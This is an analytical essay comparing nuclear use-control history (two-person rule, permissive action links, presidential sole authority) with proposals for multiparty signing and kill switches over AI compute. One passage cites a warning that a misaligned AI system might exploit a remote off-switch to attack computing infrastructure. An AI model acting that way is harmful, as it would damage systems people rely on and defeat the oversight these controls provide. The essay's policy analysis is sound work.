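# Nuclear use control as a precedent for shared authority over AI compute

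## What nuclear use control is and why AI proposals cite it

Nuclear use control is the procedures and devices that allow authorised use of a nuclear weapon and prevent unauthorised use. It includes the coded locks inside bombs, the rules that require two officers to act together, the chain of command from a head of government down to a missile crew, and the agreements by which allies share weapons. Governments have worked on it since the 1940s, and much of the work has been dividing authority between people, between organisations and occasionally between states.

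Since 2024, several writers on artificial intelligence have proposed a similar division of authority over "compute", the computing power of the large clusters of specialised chips that train and run the most capable AI models. One group of researchers named a nuclear lock as the precedent. Whether the precedent fits depends on which part of the nuclear arrangement is meant, because people use "control" for at least four different things.

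### Custody, decision, enabling and firing

*Custody* means physically holding and guarding a nuclear weapon. The *decision to use* is the political choice to attack with it. *Enabling* is the technical step that makes an inert weapon usable, often the entry of a code. *Firing* is the last physical act, such as turning launch keys or releasing a bomb from an aircraft.

A soldier with a rifle controls nearly all four layers himself. He carries the weapon and can take off the safety catch and pull the trigger, and only his orders limit his decision to fire. With nuclear weapons, the four layers are divided among different parties, and the division varies from place to place. The table compares an American missile in its silo in the United States with an American bomb that NATO assigns to a European ally's aircraft.

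| Layer | US missile at home | US bomb assigned to an allied aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Custody | US Air Force | US Air Force unit on the ally's base |
| Decision to use | US president | US president for the bomb; the ally's government for its aircraft and crew |
| Enabling | Launch crew, with codes that arrive with the order | US personnel, with a US code |
| Firing | Launch officers, turning keys together | The ally's pilot |

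With the missile, every layer belongs to one government, from the president down to a pair of junior officers. With the allied aircraft, neither government can complete the sequence alone: the ally has no code, and the United States has nobody in the cockpit. (The entry for the decision is a simplification. Analysts disagree about how much say the ally really has.)

The United States started with a cruder separation. *The President and the Bomb* (Wellerstein, 2016) traces it to an argument in mid-1945 over whether to bomb Kyoto. Henry Stimson, the civilian Secretary of War, demanded a veto over targets. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought targets were a military matter. Stimson went to President Truman and won. On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman forbade further atomic attacks without his explicit permission. Three years later he told his advisers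 that they had to treat the bomb "differently from rifles and cannons".

At first the separation was physical. The armed forces kept the non-nuclear parts of each bomb, and a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, kept the pits, which are the fissile cores. A general acting without orders could not have set off a nuclear explosion. This arrangement ended as engineers began to seal the pit inside the weapon and planners worried about a Soviet surprise attack. By the end of the Eisenhower administration, the military held about 90% of the weapons. The Kennedy administration then required permissive action links (PALs), devices in or on a weapon that prevent arming or launch until someone enters a prescribed code. Soldiers still held the weapons but could no longer use them without a code from higher authority.

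Even the early separation was less strict than it appeared. In June 1950, two days after the Korean War began, Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bomber force, made a secret agreement with the general in charge of the base that stored its bombs. It let LeMay's command take the bombs if a nuclear attack cut him off from both the president and the air force's alternate headquarters. He later explained that after a strike on Washington, nobody could know who the president would be or where to find him. He doubted that he would have retaliated for Washington alone, but he did not intend to wait until half the country was destroyed.

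The general took authority that belonged to the president, but he was also responding to a real weakness, since an arrangement that depends on one person's order gives the other side a reason to kill that person first.

### The always/never problem

Specialists divide use control into two jobs. *Positive control* ensures that a weapon works when the proper authority orders its use. *Negative control* ensures that it does not work otherwise. LeMay was worried about the positive kind; a PAL serves the negative kind. (Usage wobbles. Wellerstein writes that Kennedy's people wanted "more positive control" over the start of a nuclear war, by which he means a firmer grip by the president.)

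A government wants its nuclear weapons to always work on a valid order and never work without one. These goals can conflict because both depend on the same hardware and people. Someone carrying out a valid order must open every lock quickly, perhaps with the telephone lines down. A keypad can break, a code can go missing, and an officer whose consent is required can be dead, asleep or unconvinced.

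Requiring more steps to use a weapon makes unauthorized use less likely, but it also makes a genuine order more likely to fail. Suppose there are *n* independent steps. Each step works with probability *a* when the order is genuine, and an intruder can get past each one with probability *q*. A genuine order then succeeds with probability *aⁿ*, and an intruder succeeds with probability *qⁿ*. As an invented example, let *a* be 99% and *q* be 10%. With one step, a genuine order fails 1% of the time and an intruder succeeds 10% of the time. With three steps, a genuine order fails about 3% of the time and an intruder succeeds 0.1% of the time. With ten steps, an intruder has practically no chance, but a genuine order fails nearly 10% of the time.

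On those numbers, three locks may well be worth having, but the calculation depends heavily on the locks being independent. If all three codes are kept in one safe, an intruder has only one obstacle to get past, while each of the three keypads can still break by itself. The extra locks then reduce reliability and add almost no security. A designer therefore has to ask what each new requirement would stop that the existing ones would not, because the number of locks alone is a poor measure of security.

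The arithmetic also doesn't settle how much of one risk to accept in exchange for less of the other, which depends on what a government fears. According to Wellerstein, the American system is meant to guarantee that the president, and nobody else, can authorise nuclear use at any time, so asking what checks prevent a president from starting a nuclear war gets its logic "exactly backwards". Advisers may give their views, and the Secretary of Defense, as Wellerstein understands it, turns the president's order into a military one but cannot veto it. The two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to be present and act together, binds the commanders and crews below the president but not the president. In 1973 Major Harold Hering lost his job for asking how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president.

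A reader of Wellerstein's essay suggested that Congress should require a second or third person to approve a launch. Wellerstein doubted that Congress could easily limit the commander-in-chief by statute, and said he would rather build such a check into the technology. He also noted that if a launch requires two people, they may be unable to act or may disagree, and an enemy who knows this may find the threat of retaliation less believable. This is the always/never problem applied to the decision to launch. The United States has accepted many locks and required the participation of many people at lower levels, partly so that it could leave the decision to one person.

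### What the AI proposals ask for

Proposals to share control of AI start from chips because chips are the easiest part of AI to control. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models almost for free. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists four properties that make compute different. Large clusters are detectable because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Chips are physical objects, so their owner can keep others from using them. Computing power is easy to measure, and a handful of companies dominate the steps that produce advanced chips.

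The nineteen authors came from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and a range of universities, and said that not all of them agreed with every claim. They described a dozen or so possible policies, including "multiparty control" of training runs, the long computations that produce a model. Several parties, or a governing third party, would control a metaphorical start switch. Chips would begin processing a large job only after all the parties had signed it cryptographically, so any party could veto the job by refusing to sign. These parties, the key holders, might be government regulators, independent auditors or an international body. The authors called the idea speculative and thought that perhaps only extreme scenarios would justify it.

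Sastry and colleagues conceded that such a scheme looked drastic compared with the largely unregulated AI research of the time, but answered that nuclear weapons already use "similar mechanisms", namely PALs. They described PALs as systems that require several authorised people to unlock a weapon.

That description conflates PALs with the two-person rule. A PAL is a coded lock that opens with the right code, regardless of how many people are involved. Separate rules about staffing and who holds which code require more than one person, and those rules can exist with or without a PAL. More importantly, neither the lock nor the two-person rule gives anyone a vote on whether to use the weapon. Launch officers act together to carry out a decision that somebody else has made. Multiparty control of training runs would share the decision itself, which the American system deliberately avoids. The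 PAL is therefore a poor example of nuclear precedent for shared authority. Arrangements between governments come closer, especially the *dual key*, under which two governments must each take a physical step before a weapon can be used.

The paper treated the politics more carefully than the history. It said that requiring several signatures diffuses power, because no one actor can start a dangerous run alone, but also gives enormous power to every party with a veto. Experience with vetoes elsewhere, it added, suggests that holders can block even progress towards the goals the veto was meant to serve. The key holders would also need to know enough about a training run to judge it, and a developer may regard those details as trade secrets. As a possible remedy, the paper suggested further study of zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of proving a claim without revealing the information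 behind it.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) also suggests shared signatures, but starts from metering computation. Aguirre wants governments to prevent the building of superintelligence, partly by having a "governor" license a certain amount of computation at a time. Once the user has used up that amount, the chips need new permission. If the amounts are small, the user needs permission almost continuously, and the governor can switch a model off by withholding the next licence. In a footnote, Aguirre adds that the hardware could require signed messages from N of M different governors, so that several parties share the power. This is a *k-of-n rule*, under which at least *k* of *n* key holders must consent.

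This scheme allows authority to be shared but does not depend on it. Aguirre notes that the governor would by default be the company that sells the chips. His stricter worked example caps training at 10²⁷ operations in total and requires regular permission from a remote governor for hardware in any tightly connected cluster that can perform 10¹⁸ operations a second. A cluster of that size would need about 32 years to reach the cap, so the permission requirement would apply to clusters much less powerful than those that could break the limit by themselves. His nuclear comparisons are with enriched uranium, as a scarce material that governments can track, and with the International Atomic Energy Agency, as a model for a new inspectorate. Both concern the control of nuclear materials rather than the control of their use.

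The most exact specification came two months earlier, in *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025). Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, advocates speeding up defensive technologies without giving central authorities more power. His first choice for regulating AI was legal liability. He would support the hardware scheme if he became convinced that the world needed something more "muscular". The scheme is meant to make it possible to cut the world's available compute by roughly 90–99% for one to two years at a critical moment, to allow time to prepare.

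To do this, manufacturers would fit industrial-scale AI hardware with a trusted chip that lets the hardware keep running only if it receives all three required signatures each week from major international bodies, at least one of them not affiliated with any military. Buterin does not name the bodies. The signatures would not refer to any particular device, so in practice nobody could authorise one machine without authorising all of them. For more assurance, the chip could also require proof that the signatures had been published on a blockchain. Consumer hardware would be exempt, so stopping every covered machine is consistent with a target below 100%.

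This is *continuing authorization*, permission that lapses unless someone renews it. The signature works for every chip or for none because Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and he expects any government that regulates AI to exempt its own military. An all-or-nothing signature leaves much less room for exemptions than a legal rule, which can acquire them one at a time.

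He also argues that the switch would do developers little harm until someone used it. This is probably the weakest step in his argument. Sastry and colleagues discussed a related scheme, in which a regulator periodically renews a licence held on the chip, and warned that malicious actors, or even a misaligned AI system, might use a remote off-switch to attack the computing infrastructure that depends on it. Buterin admits that the pause button has gaps and can only be a stopgap, since he expects what takes a supercomputer today to run on a laptop about five years later.

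Buterin returned to the idea in December 2025, after Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on new AI data centres. He replied on X that it would be better to build a pause button that could cut computing power by 90–99% if the risks became more acute, according to Basu, in *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call To Pause AI Data*. In September 2026 Mark Nitzberg, of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, suggested a similar control, in which each data-centre chip must receive a keep-alive message from the authorities every minute, as reported by Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*.

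Buterin's more recent writing explains why he wants several signatories. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) argues against letting safety-minded companies race ahead and use their lead to make AI safe, which he thinks amounts to each side trusting itself with something dangerous. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that he has also suggested physically splitting a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) between jurisdictions. That would divide custody of the model, whereas the weekly signatures divide the power to keep machines running.

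Buterin's argument does not rely on nuclear precedent. In the 2025 essay he mentions nuclear policy once, citing non-proliferation as a case where slowing a technology has worked so far, and adds that such strategies "cannot work forever". A mistake about PALs therefore would not weaken his argument, which depends on whether three international bodies would sign, or refuse to sign, for the right reasons. He offers no historical case of such bodies doing so.

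## Splitting one action between two people

Armed forces use the two-person rule because one person can go mad, take a bribe or make a mistake, and a colleague who is present may notice in time. Its best-known use is in launching the Minuteman III, the American land-based intercontinental missile, but it also covers much routine work with seals, spare parts and codes.

### A Minuteman launch in order

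A launch order arrives as an Emergency Action Message, a coded text of roughly 150 characters. According to Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons*, a September 2025 study for the Federation of American Scientists, the message contains the chosen war plan, the launch time, codes that authenticate the order and codes that unlock the missiles.

Two officers in an underground launch control centre receive the message and open a safe with two locks. Each officer can open only one lock. The safe holds sealed authenticators, which are cards whose codes the officers compare with those in the message. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) require both officers to authenticate the order before they start to enable or launch any missile.

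When the codes in a launch order match, the crews assume that the order came from the president, according to Blair (2018) in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. However, the Pentagon's war room and its alternates hold all the codes in the order. The two officers are therefore checking the sender's credentials, and cannot check whether the president gave the order or why it was given.

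Next, they enter the number of the war plan, which redirects the missiles from the open ocean to their wartime targets, and unlock the missiles with the codes from the message. At the set time, each officer turns a key. Wellerstein (2018) explains in *Two-man rule* that the two keys in American silos are too far apart for one person to turn both in the short time allowed, so an officer who had seized his colleague's key would still need his colleague's help. The checklist takes a little more than a minute, and Blair estimates that as many as 400 missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of the president's order.

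A squadron has 50 missiles and five launch crews of two officers each. Both officers in a crew must turn their keys to cast the crew's single vote, and two votes fire the missiles. The rule is therefore 2-of-5 among crews and 2-of-2 within each crew. Knight-Boyle points out that the launch would still go ahead if three whole crews, six of the ten officers, refused. Refusals by four officers in four different crews would be more effective, because only one vote would remain.

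A single vote does, however, start a timer, which the U.S. Air Force sets to at least 30 minutes so that the other centres can notice the vote and send a command that inhibits the launch. This implies that a lone vote can succeed once the timer runs out if no other centre inhibits it, presumably so that one surviving centre could still retaliate after an attack.

Normally at least two centres must be able to monitor each missile and inhibit its launch. If only one can, its crew must erase the launch codes from its equipment and keep only the inhibit code, which leaves it with authority to halt a launch but not to enable one. At advanced states of readiness the crew may keep the launch codes, and the Air Force replaces the missing centre with a second crew in the same room as soon as it can. Both crews must then authenticate any order. This reflects the always/never problem, since the rules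 favour negative control in peacetime and shift in a crisis towards making sure that a valid order works.

A launch from an American submarine requires more people, reportedly four officers including the captain. Soviet submarines had their own requirements for officers' consent.

### Maintenance, seals and codes

In 2013 the U.S. Air Force defined a two-person team as two people who each hold a reliability certificate, have the right training and can promptly detect an incorrect act by the other. A guard who knows nothing about warheads could not fill this role during a warhead repair, because he would not know if the technician did something wrong. The Air Force also counted it as a violation if a lone person in a "no-lone zone" had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even without proof that he touched anything.

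Two-person teams also fit the tamper-evident seals on launch equipment and inspect them at each change of crew. Because two people can still conspire, the U.S. Air Force (2020) has someone other than the installers store and account for the seals. Before certain launch tests, a team that includes nobody who prepared the silo has to inspect it.

The U.S. Air Force pairs people who handle codes and also limits what each pair can access. No individual, courier team or installation team may have access at one time to a combination of codes and devices that reveals what is needed to enable or launch a weapon. Designers of a scheme with several signatories could borrow this rule more directly than the two keys, because it limits what people can do even when they cooperate.

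The rules are looser for the launch crew. One of the two officers may sleep on duty, but both must be awake in riskier conditions, such as when the authenticators are out of their locked container, the blast door is unsecured, or most kinds of visitors are in the room.

### One person still decides

All of this divides the carrying out of an order. Major Harold Hering, whose question about the president's sanity cost him his career, ran into the limit of the rule in 1973. He was a combat rescue pilot with several tours in Vietnam, training to be a Minuteman officer and expecting promotion. Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) recounts what followed. The Air Force pulled him out of the class and told him that the answer lay beyond his "need to know". He replied that he did need to know, "because I am a human being". A board of inquiry recommended his discharge, and after two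 years of appeals he became a long-haul lorry driver. (The article's writer, Ron Rosenbaum, admired Hering enough to dedicate a book to him, so this is a friendly account.)

The Air Force had a serious reason for not wanting such questions. Launch officers underground know almost nothing about why an order has come. If each of them judged its wisdom, they would be deciding whether to fight a nuclear war without the facts. But Hering said he would obey a lawful order, and wanted only to know that somebody above him had made sure it was lawful. The system did not require anyone to do so.

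American policy has given the president the decision to use nuclear weapons since September 1948, when the National Security Council adopted a paper known as NSC-30. Truman wanted to make their use less likely by keeping the decision away from what he called "some dashing lieutenant colonel". Officials now defend sole authority mainly by arguing that one person can answer an incoming attack within minutes.

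In Blair's account of the protocol, the president may consult all of his advisers over a secure line, or none of them. Staff in the Pentagon war room listen in, ask him to prove his identity with a code from a card nicknamed the "biscuit", and send the order out a couple of minutes later. The Secretary of Defense does not confirm the order, and by 2019 Wellerstein had accepted that a determined president could bypass the secretary.

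General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that if a president ordered a strike out of nowhere, the officers who took the call would ask what was happening and bring in senior advisers. They would also have a legal duty to refuse an illegal order. Blair found these assurances unconvincing. The Pentagon normally sends the order straight to the crews and to Strategic Command at the same time, and a message countermanding it would almost certainly come too late. Military lawyers have also approved the target plans in advance, so an order to carry one out would tend to look legal.

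Kehler and Blair are partly describing different moments. Kehler's questions would have to come before the war room transmits the order, and Blair's race begins afterwards. If so, much may depend on whether the ranking officer on duty in the war room, normally a colonel, is willing to keep questioning the commander-in-chief.

### Proposals for a second vote

Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, asks people who are reassured by the idea that the military would veto a terrible order, "why not formalize it?" He thinks an informal veto may be the worst arrangement available, because nobody knows in advance who holds it or when it applies. Legislators and outside experts have tried to formalize a veto for half a century.

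| Proposal | Who else must agree | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Dellums bill, 1972 | Congress | First use |
| Jeremy Stone, 1975 | Majority of a committee of about a dozen congressional leaders | First use |
| Markey–Lieu bill, 2017, reintroduced in 2025 | Congress, by a declaration of war that expressly authorises the strike | First use |
| Betts and Waxman, 2017 | Secretary of Defense, that the order is genuine; Attorney General, that it is legal | Except under enemy attack |
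| Gronlund, Wright and Fetter, 2018 | The next two people in the line of succession, if anyone can reach them | Any use |
| Peters bill, 2025 | Secretary of Defense, certifying to Congress that the order is valid and legal | First strike |

Knight-Boyle argues against nearly all of this. Like Wellerstein in 2016, she worries that a second official might be unreachable or disagree, which could leave the United States unable to answer an attack. She thinks a veto for the Secretary of Defense would probably fail in court because it would let an unelected person overrule the elected commander-in-chief. It would also be a weak check, because the president picks the secretary. She reluctantly concludes that sole authority may be the best system available while nuclear weapons exist, and that only abolishing them would remove the risk.

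Her objection about answering an attack is weak against most of the proposals, because they don't restrict retaliation. She herself notes that a president who orders a strike unprompted faces no deadline, so requiring a second signature would do little harm in that case. The harder problem is telling the two cases apart. If a hostile state were fuelling missiles, or a warning system reported a launch that might be false, somebody would have to decide whether a second signature was needed, and a president in a hurry would have every reason to say it was not.

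The constitutional objection is also open to dispute. Wellerstein notes that no American statute sets a procedure for nuclear use, and that the Constitution splits the war powers between the president and Congress. His own doubts concern how people would behave. He suspects that nobody backing the congressional bills expects Congress ever to approve a first strike, which would make the bills in effect a ban on first use. Yet he cites an analysis finding that individual members of Congress are often more bellicose than the president. He adds that a small group may fall into groupthink, and that each member of a large group can leave the responsibility to the others. Blair warned that the Attorney General's certificate would be a rubber stamp unless lawyers settled firm guidelines beforehand.

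### How two people fail together

The two-person rule probably fails most often because people stop following it. Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, studied nuclear command posts in the Pacific for the RAND Corporation around 1960. In his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), he recalled that two officers were supposed to be on duty at all times and to handle an order jointly. But one man was often alone at night, and officers had informally arranged for either to be able to act without the other. By his account, they did not want to miss a genuine order because a colleague had stepped out. This evidence is one man's recollection, published more than fifty years later.

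A similar but smaller breach of the two-person rule came to light in 2013. The Air Force had disciplined missile officers at two bases for leaving a launch centre's blast door open while one of the crew slept. This broke the rule because a sleeping officer cannot watch his colleague or an intruder. It did not bring anyone close to launching a missile, because a launch would still have required the codes from a valid order.

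A 2007 flight shows a different weakness. On 30 August, a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles under one wing. Ground crews had meant to load missiles with dummy warheads. Several people handled the load, but the bomber's navigator inspected only the missiles under the other wing, which did carry dummies. Nobody noticed that the nuclear warheads were missing for about 36 hours.

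At Minot, the first checks to fail were the inventory and the inspection meant to tell live warheads from dummies. There were enough people, but they all then believed the warheads were dummies, and a second person who shares the first person's false belief adds very little. The two-person rule lapsed as a result, and the bomber stood overnight without the guard that nuclear weapons require because nobody knew it was carrying any.

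In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed cheating on the monthly proficiency tests at Malmstrom, a missile base in Montana. Dozens of launch officers had shared answers or kept quiet about others who did, and nine commanders lost their posts. The failure was in how crews were trained and certified, not directly in the two-person rule. But the rule relies on each officer being competent enough to spot the other's errors and willing to report them, and the cheating cast doubt on both.

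Collusion to launch is the most serious possibility and the least documented. Blair, a former Minuteman officer, told Rosenbaum that he had worked out how to launch his missiles without authorisation. His word is the only evidence for this, and Slate gives the number of missiles as 200 in one passage and 150 in another. The United States fitted coded locks to its silo-based missiles in 1977, by Blair's dating. After that, two officers who agreed to start a war would still have needed a code that only a higher command centre could send.

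## Locking the weapon with a code

The two-person rule assumes that both officers serve the same government. For some of the nuclear bombs the United States kept in Europe around 1960, the guard was American but the pilot served an ally. The permissive action link (PAL) was originally meant to solve this problem.

### American bombs on allied runways

In November and December 1960, members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear weapons for Congress, visited 15 nuclear installations in eight countries between Britain and Turkey. American law let allies own aircraft and missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, but the weapons themselves had to stay in American possession. In Germany and Turkey, the visitors saw allied aircraft ready for take-off with live American bombs aboard and allied pilots in the cockpits. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry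 with a carbine. One visitor asked the sentry in Germany what he would do if the pilot suddenly decided to take off. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who was advising the committee, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

The details of that exchange are uncertain, but the committee's chairman, Chet Holifield, confirmed the general picture in September 1962. At a closed session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), he told General Lyman Lemnitzer, who was about to take command of NATO's forces in Europe, that "it was just a token custody on our part". Holifield feared spies and saboteurs, and also a "Colonel's Revolt" in which allied officers seized the weapons. He also had a legal complaint. The Atomic Energy Act referred to possession and never to custody, and most members of Congress believed the United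 States still possessed the bombs in the ordinary sense. He thought that if practice had changed, Congress should change the law rather than leave a fiction in place.

During the tour, Agnew had suggested an electronic lock whose master control would stay in American hands. In January 1961 he described a small coded receiver deep inside the weapon that would keep the arming circuits disconnected until the right code arrived through a cable. At a closed hearing, the committee saw an early version with a four-digit code. Two custodians would each know two of the digits, and the switch took between 30 seconds and two and a half minutes to unlock.

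Most of the development took place at Sandia, the laboratory in New Mexico that engineers the non-nuclear parts of American weapons. Stevens (2001), a safety engineer, recalls in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* that Sandia was competing for the work with the weapons laboratory at Livermore in California. Marvin Gustavson of Livermore promoted an extreme version of the lock in a passage of a joint report. Stevens tried to remove the passage in 1961, but Sandia gave in when Livermore threatened to withdraw its endorsement. The Atomic Energy Commission later gave Sandia the lead, and Sandia adapted Livermore's design, which was much more resistant to tampering.

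### Kennedy's order and the military's objection

President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to the allies until plans for the locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. The Federation of American Scientists' *NSAM List* shows that Kennedy had issued a memorandum on protecting NATO's weapons from unauthorised use as early as April 1961. On 6 June 1962, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) committed the government to buying the locks, called permissive action links (PALs), for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether for American or allied forces.

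Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had given him five options a week earlier. The cheapest, at about $3 million, covered the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and the bombs on allied alert aircraft. Kennedy chose the broadest, which also covered American units, weapons based in Britain and carrier aircraft in European waters. Wiesner expected it to cost about $23 million and be finished in August 1964.

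Wiesner also listed four possible aims for the locks, in order of difficulty. The first was to stop one deranged individual, and the second was to meet the legal requirement for American control. The third was to prevent American or allied troops from using weapons without permission in a crisis or in battle. The fourth was to make a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that had seized it. Wiesner thought that existing precautions already partly met the first aim, and that the new equipment would probably meet it fully. He thought the equipment would "certainly deter" unauthorised use by troops, but he did not think it could fully protect a stolen weapon. That would need a mechanism that destroyed the weapon if somebody tried to bypass the lock.

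The armed services opposed the locks from the start. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no one device could improve both safety and readiness, and that the weapons in Europe were safe enough given the missions they had to be ready for. By 1962 Lemnitzer accepted that locks were useful where foreign troops could reach a weapon, but he did not want to rush them onto weapons that only Americans held. He told the committee that communications in a nuclear war would be "tenuous", and that a Soviet strike on one headquarters could leave American units with bombs that did not work. "We can be disarmed in effect", he said. The committee had seen reason for this worry on its tour, when it found one base relying on local commercial telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris.

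Holifield largely agreed with him. The committee had wanted a lock against saboteurs and mutinous allies, and Kennedy had extended it to American units. Administration officials argued for treating all NATO forces alike. Holifield thought the law required a separate judgement about each ally, and that locks on American ships would only cause delay.

Wiesner answered the objection about readiness on two grounds. He judged the hardware simple enough not to make the weapons less reliable, and he pointed out that a headquarters able to send an order to fire could send a few digits with it. The second point holds only if someone is sending an order. Eisenhower had given certain commanders permission in advance to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach the president, and Knight-Boyle notes that Kennedy left those instructions in force. A commander who was cut off might therefore have had the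 authority to fire but no code. Wiesner's fallback was to release the code to the American custodian in the field when circumstances demanded it. That would restore readiness, but also the risk of unauthorised use, at the moment when troops under attack had the strongest motive for it.

Engineers first called the device a "prescribed action link". Officials later changed "prescribed" to "permissive", hoping it would sound better to soldiers. The name probably did less to persuade them than the practical argument that commanders could scatter locked bombs in a crisis, so that one Soviet strike could not destroy them all, and still control who could use them.

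Installation took far longer than Wiesner had estimated. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the programme top priority in March of that year. Eleven years later, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger discovered that many shorter-range weapons still had no PAL, and fitting them took another two years. In 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had only mechanical locks.

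### From combination locks to coded switches

Under the US government's definition, a PAL can use any "prescribed discrete code or combination" and can include equipment outside the weapon. The definition covers both a padlock-like dial and a microelectronic switch, and American engineers built both.

| Type | Code length | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | 3 to 5 digits | Blocks a part or circuit that the weapon needs |
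| Category A | 4 digits | Electromechanical switch inside missile warheads |
| Category B | 4 digits | Entry from an aircraft cockpit; later models limit wrong attempts |
| Category C | 6 digits | Limits wrong attempts |
| Category D | 6 digits | Accepts several codes, including codes for training and for disabling the weapon |
| Category F | 12 digits | Disables the weapon after repeated wrong codes |

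(Much about these devices is still secret, and public accounts differ on details. Category C may have been only a late model of Category B.)

The limit on wrong attempts is important because a four-digit code has only 10,000 possible values, and a thief with unlimited attempts would eventually find the right one. If the lock allowed five attempts, a figure chosen only for illustration, the thief's chance of guessing the code would be one in 2,000. With six digits the chance would fall to one in 200,000, and with twelve to one in 200 billion.

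A thief who cannot open a lock may try to bypass it. The early locks gave limited protection against this, as Wiesner had warned. Engineers at Livermore doubted that they could build an indestructible lock, so they tried to make the weapon fail if anybody tampered with it. By 1964 they had shown that this could work. In the later categories of lock, tampering or entering too many wrong codes disables the weapon until a factory in the United States rebuilds it.

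If attackers are about to overrun a storage site, the guards can also deliberately make a weapon permanently useless without causing a nuclear explosion. Disabling a weapon does not require the ability to fire it, so the United States can give the guards only the power to disable it. If they disable one by mistake, the United States loses one warhead, which is a much smaller loss than firing one by mistake would cause.

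### Locks and accident safety

Stevens distinguishes a PAL from the devices that stop a bomb from exploding in a crash or a fire, though the two are easy to confuse. Those devices are for nuclear detonation safety, which concerns explosions that happen spontaneously or through accident. American designers set the acceptable chance at one in a million for each exposure to an accident. A PAL is for use control, which concerns a person who has got past the guards and wants a nuclear explosion. Stevens thought no meaningful probability could be put on this, because it depends on who the person is and what he can do.

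Safety devices, which guard against accidents, are designed differently from code locks, which guard against unauthorized use. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) traces safety devices back to the early bombs and their separate cores. Later warheads have sensors that prevent arming until the warhead has gone through the accelerations of a real flight. They also need an arming signal with a pattern so unusual that a short circuit is very unlikely to produce it. Engineers do not normally keep this pattern secret, because secrecy gives no protection against accidents such as fires, whereas an unlock code stops protecting the weapon once the wrong person learns it.

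When a B-52 crashed near Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961, all but one of the safeguards on one of its two bombs failed. A coded switch might have added another break in the circuit, but preventing accidental detonation was a problem for safety engineers. A saboteur with the right code could still set off a weapon that had passed every crash test.

### Issuing, changing and withholding codes

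The bombs in Europe stay locked until a higher headquarters releases the code to the American custodians. According to *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020), technicians unlock the PALs on long-range missile warheads before they fit the warheads to the missiles. The codes that a Minuteman crew receives in a launch order therefore unlock the missile and its launch equipment, not the warhead. Similarly, when B-1 bombers stood on alert, ground crews unlocked the bombs before take-off, and a separate coded system kept the aircrew from releasing them.

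The president's "biscuit" only identifies him, and military headquarters hold the unlock codes. Deciding how many headquarters should have them is another form of the always/never problem. Donald Cotter, who led Sandia's early work on advanced PALs, later wrote that spreading codes too widely would weaken control, and that keeping them in too few places would let an enemy paralyse the force by destroying them. American planners gave a lot of weight to surviving an attack, so a fairly wide range of headquarters hold the codes, though the commanders of individual weapons do not.

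A president can release codes selectively. If he orders a limited strike, the crews receive a code that lets them fire particular missiles at particular targets. They have the launch keys for their other missiles but cannot use them. Blair and colleagues worry that a president who is about to board a helicopter, and who fears losing contact, may also authorise back-up strikes in case missiles fail or the enemy escalates. He might even release a universal code that unlocks every land-based and submarine missile. The command centres could then order further launches without going back to him, and a submarine out of contact could fire without any order.

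The three writers can only guess how much a president would release. They give plausible motives but cite no case or exercise in which one did so. They make a stronger case that a code is much harder to withdraw than to withhold. To cancel a code that crews already have, the National Security Agency must issue new ones, and couriers must carry them with the associated equipment to every missile base and submarine. A base often needs a full day for the change. A submarine may take days or weeks to reach port, and until then its crew can still fire.

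A newer code management system, which became fully operational in November 2001, lets custodians more quickly recode and relock bombs and other weapons with PALs. They still have to be with the weapon to do it.

### How many people a PAL needs

Wiesner's memo to Kennedy is good evidence against the claim by Sastry and colleagues that a PAL takes several people to unlock. He wrote that commanders could hold the code at any level they chose, and that the American custodial officer could hold it himself. Unlocking the same bomb might therefore take one lieutenant or a chain of people reaching up to the president, depending only on who knew the code.

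Press accounts from the time fit this. *N.A.T.O. Allies Have Nuclear Warheads*, a 1965 newspaper report, described the principle as a positive action by "an American custodian", in the singular.

The description by Sastry and colleagues has some merit, though. The version the committee saw in 1961 split the code between two people, and some of the mechanical locks had longer combinations so that two people could know half each. A split code is a simple 2-of-2 rule. But the switch would accept both halves from one person who had learned them, so the rule depends on each custodian keeping his half secret. Both custodians were American and took orders from the same headquarters, so the split protected that headquarters against a single rogue soldier but gave nobody else a say in the weapon's use.

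Later PALs moved further from shared consent. A Category D switch stores six codes, any one of which can unlock the weapon, so a headquarters can unlock different groups of weapons with different transmissions. As a *k*-of-*n* rule, this is 1-of-6, which requires no agreement.

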